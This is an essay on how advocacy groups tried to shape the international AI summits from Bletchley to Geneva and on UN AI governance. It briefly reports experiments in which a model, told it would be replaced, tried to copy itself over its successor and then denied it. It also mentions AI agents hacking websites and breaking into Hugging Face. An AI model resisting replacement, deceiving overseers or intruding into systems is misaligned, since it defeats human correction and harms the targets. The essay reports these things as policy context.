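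The recommendations had very little effect that anyone can trace to the summit. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported one outside reference to the panel, in an environmental charity's write-up of an event on AI and climate, and asked readers to send in others. In *AI Funders Conference*, Tim Davies (2026), who led the project, told a meeting of charity funders about follow-up work by his own organisation and its partners, not by the summit's host. The closest equivalent to a continuing panel was a group of six members of the public who advised an £850,000 research programme in 2024 and 2025. They influenced its surveys and grant decisions, and helped present its findings to parliamentarians. At the time of the talk, Davies was also planning a "Citizens Track" for a United Nations dialogue on AI that July, in response to the first recommendation,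 on global governance.

The panel showed that a small group of newcomers can produce usable proposals within the week of a summit, so hosts can no longer say that public input takes too long.

### A wish list from Paris

The French organisers gave some side events official status. There were about 70 on 11 February 2025 alone, the day the leaders met, according to the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025). That morning it held an official side event on empowering civil society in the global governance of AI, with six partners including The Future Society, Wikimedia France and Connected by Data. Close to 100 experts attended in person or online.

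The programme brought both kinds of groups together. Sarah Andrew of the campaign group Avaaz described cases of AI harming citizens, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI explained how to use ratings to hold large companies to account. Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project spoke about African civil society. Renaissance Numérique presented its appeal for open selection, replies and funding, which by then had over 80 signatories, about twice as many as when it came out.

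Participants then drew up a "Civil Society Wish List for Improved AI Governance". Governments had already settled the Paris Statement, so the organisers aimed the list at later summits and promised to publish it and send it to the next host, India. The following day, around 30 people attended a "Recovery Brunch" arranged by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Society Institute, where they were invited to contribute. Three days after the event, the list had not been published, and there is no known reply from the Indian organisers. India did open its summit to the public, but its government had its own reason to do so because it wanted a large popular event. Only a comparison of a dated list with India's plans could show whether the Paris meeting influenced that decision.

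Volunteers organised the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), held in Paris just before the summit, on less than $5,000. It had over 800 registrations for its online and in-person meetings. The organisers expected 30 or 40 proposals for talks and received more than 120, ranging from work with grassroots communities in Namibia to experiments by Meta. Yet Davies and Tennison (2025) concluded in *The Participatory Turn* that efforts to bring the public into decisions on AI, including the consultation before Paris, had stayed "firmly on the margin" of the summit week.

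Much the same happened in New Delhi a year later, when PAIRS had over 90 presentations. For a few minutes, delegates at the British pavilion in the exhibition hall could hear recorded comments from Luton school students on AI in education. Tim Davies (2026), in *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, guessed that such testimony made up less than 1% of what delegates might have come across. The figure is an impression, and Davies campaigns for such testimony, but even several times as much would have been easy to miss.

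### Expert meetings around the Paris summit

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris alongside the summit. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand who attended, recorded an unusually wide range of speakers in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that the main problems with AI are social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's. Max Tegmark of FLI said that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence and that countries should prevent it. The journalist Maria Ressa blamed online information systems for the election of autocrats. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's environmental costs, wanted regulators to demand full figures on energy and emissions.

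Rights groups and frontier-safety groups rarely share a programme like that, so the meeting was useful. Knott then asked how the content of such events could "work its way into the agreements signed by the leaders". The main obstacle was probably timing rather than lack of access, since officials had already finished the text. Knott lists Stiglitz, Ressa, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio among the people at the summit proper. They could speak to officials in the corridors, but the Statement still did not mention the International AI Safety Report.

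Experts also disagreed among themselves. At another conference that week, on AI, science and society, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval". Ministers could have cited such remarks as scientific support for ignoring the safety report.

Other meetings covered subjects that the main programme had left out. At a workshop on the national safety institutes, speakers called the summit a wasted opportunity and said that companies should have presented their safety processes for criticism. China's equivalent of a safety institute held its own event, where Tegmark and other foreign guests argued for cooperation between China and the United States. The event produced no text, but it gave an American campaigner a chance to make that case to Chinese officials and scientists, which the main programme did not.

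On the evening of 11 February, Bengio presented the safety report at a law firm's offices, in a session that Renaissance Numérique organised with Microsoft and the think tank Impact AI. Van de Blankevoort (2025) summarised the session two months later in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*. Bengio told the audience that scientists disagree about how fast AI will advance. He described experiments in which a model read that a newer version would replace it, tried to copy itself over the new version, and afterwards denied doing so. He thought that companies were investing too little in studying such risks because they were competing on capabilities, and that they lacked incentives such as the threat of liability.

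The panellists, who came from Microsoft, the Partnership on AI, the OECD and Singapore's safety institute, instead agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of scientific consensus on AI risks and how to measure them. Both diagnoses may be right, but they lead to different policies. Governments should fund research and common standards if consensus is missing, and pass laws if incentives are. The published conclusions follow the panel and do not return to liability. Microsoft, one of the event's partners, is among the companies that would face it.

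This event did reach officials. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, shared a panel with the co-director of one of the safety institutes and said she hoped the institutes would help develop the OECD's framework for managing risk. Their work would continue whatever the Paris Statement contained. But neither official needed persuading that safety matters, and neither was responsible for the summit.

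### Refusing the summit's terms

On 7 February 2025 a group of French organisations launched Hiatus, a coalition against the mass deployment of AI initiated by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The opening of its manifesto appears in jmfouquer's repost, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025). The coalition accused the government of subordinating public policy to the interests of the technology industry and pointed to AI's human and environmental costs. It also rejected the idea that AI must bring progress as long as certain risks are taken into account. A strong safety session at the summit would not have satisfied Hiatus, because managing AI's risks still allows its deployment to go ahead.

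The Statement is no measure of the coalition's success, because the coalition did not ask for seats or new wording. It promised joint actions over the following months. After the summit, La Quadrature du Net wrote that Europe was rushing to imitate America and China, and named several grievances that campaigners could pursue, including a bill to simplify economic life, then before the National Assembly. It said the bill would let data centres bypass local planning and environmental rules. It also blamed the growth of data centres in Marseille for delays in supplying electricity to cruise ships, which went on burning fuel beside a residential district. If such a bill lost its exemptions, or a town refused a data centre, the coalition might deserve some credit, though so might residents and opposition deputies.

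The counter-summit of 10 February was about AI's effects on work. Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l’I.A. (Intelligence Articielle)* (2025) announced it for the afternoon of the summit's first day, at the Théâtre de la Concorde in Paris. Its organisers included Éric Barbier, a regional newspaper journalist who handles generative AI for the journalists' union SNJ. About twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing artists, actors and trade unionists, were to describe what AI was already doing to their jobs. The organisers expected the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, and the actor Vincent Elbaz to attend.

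The organisers wanted to show what the official summit kept out of view. The date suited that purpose because journalists from around the world were in Paris to hear about investment, and a dubbing artist who has lost work to a synthetic voice is an easy person to interview. Press reports and the unions' later bargaining would be the places to look for results, since the programme shows only what the organisers planned.

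### Protests about extinction

PauseAI demonstrated around the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and organised its broadest protests for the Paris summit, between 7 and 11 February 2025. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 cities in 16 countries, from New York and Melbourne to Kinshasa and N'Djaména, with details for two cities still to come. PauseAI wanted governments to make safety the focus of the summit, work on treaties to limit the most serious risks, plan international bodies to enforce those treaties, and share good practice. The list shows that PauseAI had volunteers in many places, but not how many people came.

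The one figure for London is the seven people marked as going on Luma's *International Paris AI Summit Protest*, the registration page for a gathering in Parliament Square. The crowd may have been larger, since people can join a protest without registering, but nothing on the page suggests a mass event. The London organisers also had a different demand. They accused the French government of giving in to lobbying and asked the British government to "do better" by discussing the threat of extinction.

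Days later Britain declined to sign the Statement. The timing is very weak evidence that the small demonstration influenced the decision, and ministers never mentioned extinction when they explained the refusal.

PauseAI did better that June with its campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which focused on one missing document and one written promise. Summits attract more press coverage, but nobody attending was responsible for answering a demand for a treaty.

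Pause IA, the French group, also planned a day of talks in Paris on 8 or 9 February, the weekend before the summit. In its *Presentation Document*, written before it had confirmed an auditorium, the group hoped for over 200 participants, at least ten partner organisations and wide press coverage. It meant to present a draft international treaty and hold a competition for young researchers. It also aimed to produce concrete proposals for the summit, but the talks would be too late to affect the Statement. The group could still use the event to recruit members and brief journalists.

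### How a side event can reach a decision

An open fringe can be convenient for a host, because officials can point to a week of lively debate in the same city while the summit itself discusses something else. In 2023 the British government hardly needed the Fringe for this. It relied on its own events, which it called part of a "truly inclusive public dialogue", and did not mention the Fringe in its account of its outreach. According to the City AM article, whose author had questioned the AI minister on the subject, the only parts open to the public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. In Paris the official label was useful to both sides, because it put Renaissance Numérique's meeting in the summit's programme and gave the host one more civil society event to count.

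Groups still have good reasons to accept the side-event label. Renaissance Numérique would have lost an audience and gained nothing by refusing it, because the French government would still have had 69 other side events to count that day. The harm comes if organisers later describe a full room as proof of influence and stop asking what the host did with their proposals.

A minister's attendance is weak evidence that an event influenced policy. On 7 February Clara Chappaz, the French AI minister, attended a meeting on citizens and AI at which an official advisory council presented its opinions on jobs and the environment, but EU governments had finished approving the Statement the evening before. Written summaries can also mislead. In its account of the events before Bletchley, the British government reported a call for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, and added that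 the UK would be well placed to lead it. Within days it had commissioned Bengio to produce one. Participants may have given officials the idea, or officials may have picked out a comment that supported a plan they already had. Minutes from the event and an earlier draft of the plan would show which.

One Connected by Data project had a clearer path from discussion to decision. In October 2025 the group worked with the Department for Education on a toolkit for school classes to debate generative AI. Pupils voted on statements, some written by the department, and sent in comments. The department was drafting a document that could use their answers. Davies says the results directly influenced new national safety standards for AI products in schools, strengthening the rules against tools that manipulate pupils' emotions or pretend to be human. He was reporting on his own project, but the claim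 is specific enough to check against the earlier standards.

No summit host has set up anything similar for the side events. An organiser could ask for a small version by inviting the official responsible for the draft, meeting while the wording can still change, and requesting a written answer to two or three proposals. Davies has suggested a "citizen hub" inside the venue, where members of the public could talk to delegates and have a room to retreat to, as young people did at a United Nations internet forum he helped with in Egypt. The hub would let the public reach delegates who never attend fringe events, but it would need floor space and the host's permission, and Hiatus would presumably not want either.

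## Staying in the summit series or going elsewhere

After Paris, advocacy groups could try again at the next summit in New Delhi, press governments to change how the series works, take their demands to other meetings, or stop taking part. Several did more than one of these. For example, a CeSIA researcher was a main author of the Oxford-led plan to reform the series, and CeSIA also helped launch a call at the United Nations for international limits on AI.

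### What staying brought in New Delhi

India opened its February 2026 summit to the public, and published attendance figures differ widely. Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo report 600,000 recorded participants in a Brookings commentary. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a Brookings commentary by other writers who attended, gives 300,000. The larger figure may count people once for each day they came, though neither commentary explains its number. Most of these people must have come for the exhibition and the public talks, so neither total shows how many had access to ministers.

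The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held a closed meeting in New Delhi on science, safety and society, which India's electronics ministry recognised as an official pre-summit event. The Indian government's principal scientific adviser attended. As it had in Paris, the Future of Life Institute (2026) fitted its advice to the host's plans. It expected the summit to advance a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory that a group of states would govern together, but the summit ended without governments founding one.

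Rights groups used the open access to bring people who could rarely afford the earlier meetings. The Global Network Initiative reports in *From Delhi to Geneva* that, with an Indian research centre, it brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from Africa, Asia and other regions outside the rich world, and ran two full-day events. Alanoca and Okolo also mention a research colloquium for the Global South and a gathering called AI Safety Connect. They think such parallel events are becoming the regular meeting place for the ethics and safety communities as the official programme narrows.

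Critics complained about where and when they could speak. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, praised the summit's openness but objected that civil society was excluded on the leaders' day. She also noted that the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room as the last session of the last day. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, mapped the agenda and found little space for questions about who holds power over AI and who answers for its harms.

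The New Delhi Declaration lists safety as one of seven themes, under the heading of secure and trusted AI, and relies on voluntary, industry-led measures. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found principles in it but no means of accountability or enforcement. This probably made it easier for the United States to endorse the text after refusing the Paris one. The American delegation also had a new programme at the summit to connect partner countries' companies to American AI technology, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a Washington think tank that works on advanced AI. China's delegation promoted its own plan for global governance.

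Amnesty International gave the harshest verdict. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, its research and campaigns director, Erika Guevara Rosas, called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. She contrasted India's talk of democratising AI with the state's use of facial recognition and automated welfare systems. Amnesty had documented one such welfare system in Telangana that cut thousands of people off from help with food, income and housing.

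Guevara Rosas also said that strong civil society engagement was "woefully absent from the start". This is too strong for the summit as a whole, given the side events, but fair for the most important sessions. Her point about results is harder to answer, since four summits have produced no binding rules, though no host had promised any. A group that wants clear legal prohibitions, as Amnesty does, has a better chance of getting them from a parliament than from any version of these summits.

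Tim Davies of Connected by Data, who had heard little public testimony in New Delhi, drew a milder conclusion. He wrote that there was plenty of research on what the public wants from AI, but that delegates could too easily miss it. He thought campaigners were partly responsible for showing it to them, and suggested a worldwide casebook of public views and a large shared stand at the next exhibition. These ideas are cheap and practical, but they depend on delegates being willing to listen, and Davies admits that some people in the field have an incentive to dismiss public opinion.

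### The two-track proposal

The most detailed plan for reform, the Oxford-led memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (January 2025), proposed one track on advanced AI for a few governments and another on public benefits for many. Its 30 authors include Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, several Chinese researchers and two people at Google DeepMind, and they state that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI's Campos and Touzet have both supported the two-track format.

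The paper proposes that the core governments choose each host from among themselves, two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate, with a small permanent staff to keep records. Officials would also meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises. These meetings could have made a difference to the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, because somebody would have had to report on them before Paris.

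The case for a small core group is that a few governments can agree faster than many. The authors cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They accept that separating advanced AI from other AI may be artificial, but think the risks justify the separation.

The memo's provisional list for the core track has 15 countries and the EU. It includes no African or Latin American country, and it leaves out Switzerland, which under the memo's rules could not have bid to host the 2027 summit. Rights groups would have no place in the core track and might not fit the second one, which is about how AI can serve the public. Campaigners on dismissal by algorithm and police facial recognition could find that neither track covers their issues, because these are neither frontier risks nor public benefits.

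An update in July 2026 renewed the proposal and warned that growing public engagement should not take away from sustained work on frontier AI. By then governments had announced hosts up to 2028, giving roughly the notice the memo recommended. But the United Arab Emirates had its own reasons to want a summit, so this is weak evidence of the memo's influence. The memo's other main requests remain unmet.

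Rights groups have asked for different rules, such as published selection criteria and replies to contributions. Alanoca and Okolo add that organisers should include civil society in designing the agenda, choose dates that suit people from different regions, and help with visas and costs. Any host could do these things alone, but the next host could drop them. Lasting rules would need a permanent secretariat to apply them, and the frontier-safety groups also want one to track promises. Both kinds of group could campaign for it together without agreeing on which risks come first.

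Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and charities, has taken on some of a secretariat's work. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), it promised to track past and future summit commitments and to hold regular calls so that its partners could advise the Swiss hosts. This could be useful, though the organisation will have to show that its tracker is willing to embarrass its company partners.

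### Singapore and the call for red lines

On 26 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, Singapore hosted a scientific meeting on AI safety. More than 100 people from eleven countries attended, including researchers from leading American and Chinese organisations. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell helped plan it. The participants produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and keep control of them after release. They argued that rivals can benefit from sharing some of this research, just as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

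This was close to the technical exchange that Campos and Touzet had suggested, modelled on the 1955 nuclear conference, and it had the advantage of including people from AI companies. It gave safety researchers the serious discussion they had found lacking in Paris. But the participants could agree partly because they asked for so little. No government had to sign anything, and a company can support research on controlling AI without delaying a product.

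CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley asked for much more in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations had signed it. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement.

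The organisers left the exact limits to governments but gave examples, such as mass surveillance and AI systems that copy themselves. Rights groups have long campaigned against mass surveillance and frontier-safety groups worry about self-copying systems, so both could support the call without settling their usual argument. Two days after the launch, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He was not answering the call directly, but its organisers could hardly hope for an enforceable agreement without the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

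Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before it, UN secretary-general António Guterres was still asking them to begin discussing a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Governments did start issuing calls of their own that autumn. The table sets them beside the two earlier texts.

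| Text | Who backed it | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, spring 2025 | Scientists and other experts from eleven countries | Shared priorities for safety research |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 public figures and 70 organisations | An enforceable agreement on limits by the end of 2026 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Finland and Norway, then 32 states in all and the European Commission | Human control of frontier models |
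| Paris call, November 2026 | 17 states and 10 AI developers | Independent evaluations, incident reporting, ways to interrupt a model |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | More investment in the Global South's AI capacity |

The numbers of backers for the Nordic and Paris calls come from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Paris call is a surprising reversal by Macron, whose summit had given these subjects little room. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control. Mistral, which had never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, took part in the meeting that launched the call. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, so Mistral could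 fail to keep this promise too.

It is hard to credit campaigners with these calls. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that the Bridgetown summit came out of concern about recent incidents in which AI models hacked into websites. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The organisers of the red-lines call may have prepared some governments for this moment, as the existential-risk groups did in Britain before 2023, but nobody has shown which officials used their work.

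### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Unlike the summit series, the UN has a permanent staff, universal membership and standing procedures. Over 170 countries took part in the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Guterres later said that 111 of them had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

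The UN's broad membership suits the rights groups' argument that the people affected by AI should help govern it. Gill, who helped organise Bridgetown, said that AI risks arise wherever people use systems without proper safeguards, not just in a few American and Chinese laboratories. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the scientific panel, reported in Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, which makes safety tests in English a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

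The United Nations required everyone who registered for the July meeting to have a formal link to an organisation, so a member of a citizens' panel would have needed a charity or university to put their name forward. Connected by Data had hoped to bring public voices to Geneva that month, and it wanted the scientific panel to treat public engagement as a kind of evidence. Davies did not expect the panel's first reports to cover this in depth.

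The UN has little influence over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to frontier-safety groups. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants governments to write a framework within a year and include independent oversight. Participants in Bridgetown also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. But the Bridgetown text is a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office in December. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split that would make any shared framework difficult.

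The UN and the summits may therefore suit different requests. A union in Nairobi that wants help for its country's regulator can talk to more governments at the Dialogue. A group that wants American and Chinese developers to accept outside testing still needs those two governments, and Washington was at least willing to attend the New Delhi summit and sign a weak text.

### The case for not taking part

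The AI Now Institute, whose director told ministers at Bletchley that few people like her were in the room, has since asked whether to engage with the summits at all. It is a good question, partly because a critic's name on the programme lets a host claim that it consulted critics, even if nobody came to hear her speak. A small group may also spend weeks on visas, panels and receptions that it could have spent on a court case or a bill at home. Guevara Rosas described the summits as places where industry and government deepen their alliances, and anyone who agrees with her has little reason to attend.

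But if critics stay away, nobody contradicts the companies. In New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI played down AI's energy use by remarking that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human. Alanoca and Okolo argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society is not involved. An outsider can answer Altman in an article, but ministers who heard him may never read it.

A boycott also works only if the host will notice. If the unions had refused to go to Bletchley, the British government would have lost nothing, because it had not invited them. A refusal from AI Now or Amnesty would matter more, since their presence helps a host look open. Such a group would probably achieve more by publishing its conditions months in advance, such as a speaking slot on the leaders' day and a written reply to its proposals, and attending only if the host accepts them. No group is known to have changed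 a host's plans by staying away. AlgorithmWatch's refusal to join the Coalition for Sustainable AI did not stop France from launching it.

### Geneva in June 2027

The Swiss government will hold the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities for it: using AI for prosperity and progress, and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. In June 2025, when the Swiss Federal Council first set out its reasons for hosting, it also said that a summit could highlight international law and fundamental rights. Neither appears in the two priorities, but rights groups can quote the Council's earlier statement to the government.

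The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's yearly event, and alongside the third PAIRS symposium on public participation. This should make it easier for small groups to combine trips. In NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said he wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue. No host has come closer to the reformers' main request, although he did not promise a secretariat.

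Road to Geneva, a series of events before the summit, will include consultations open to civil society. The communications office's August 2026 outline does not specify who will be admitted to the main sessions or whether contributors will receive replies. Money could also be a problem. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) puts the cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and reports that sponsors are not to have undue influence. That budget leaves little to bring people from poorer countries to Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and gives the host more reason to keep its sponsors happy.

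Advocates' goals for Geneva have changed during 2026. ICT4Peace ran an invitation-only workshop for the Swiss in April, but it also collected 55 written submissions. According to the foundation's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), contributors mostly wanted Switzerland to use its reputation as a trusted convener and to produce practical tools that would stay useful after the summit. Because of the meeting's confidentiality rule, the report names no contributors, so a group whose idea appears in Geneva may have trouble proving where it came from.

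By September the foundation's founder, Daniel Stauffacher, was making more pointed demands. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) lists his article in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung arguing that it was time for Switzerland to act on the extreme risks of AI, and another in Le Temps that opened with the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He made the same case in November at a conference in China, to which the country's internet regulator had invited him. By contrast, an article in Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* expresses hope that Geneva will move past arguments about doom and blind acceleration, and attributes part of the public's distrust to alarmist stories.

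If the Swiss follow roughly the French timetable, the wording will be open to change from late March to late May 2027. The UN will hold its second Global Dialogue in New York in May, during that period, so a group that can afford to go could ask the same governments for the same sentence at both meetings. A group that can afford only one trip might do better to visit the officials in Bern in April.
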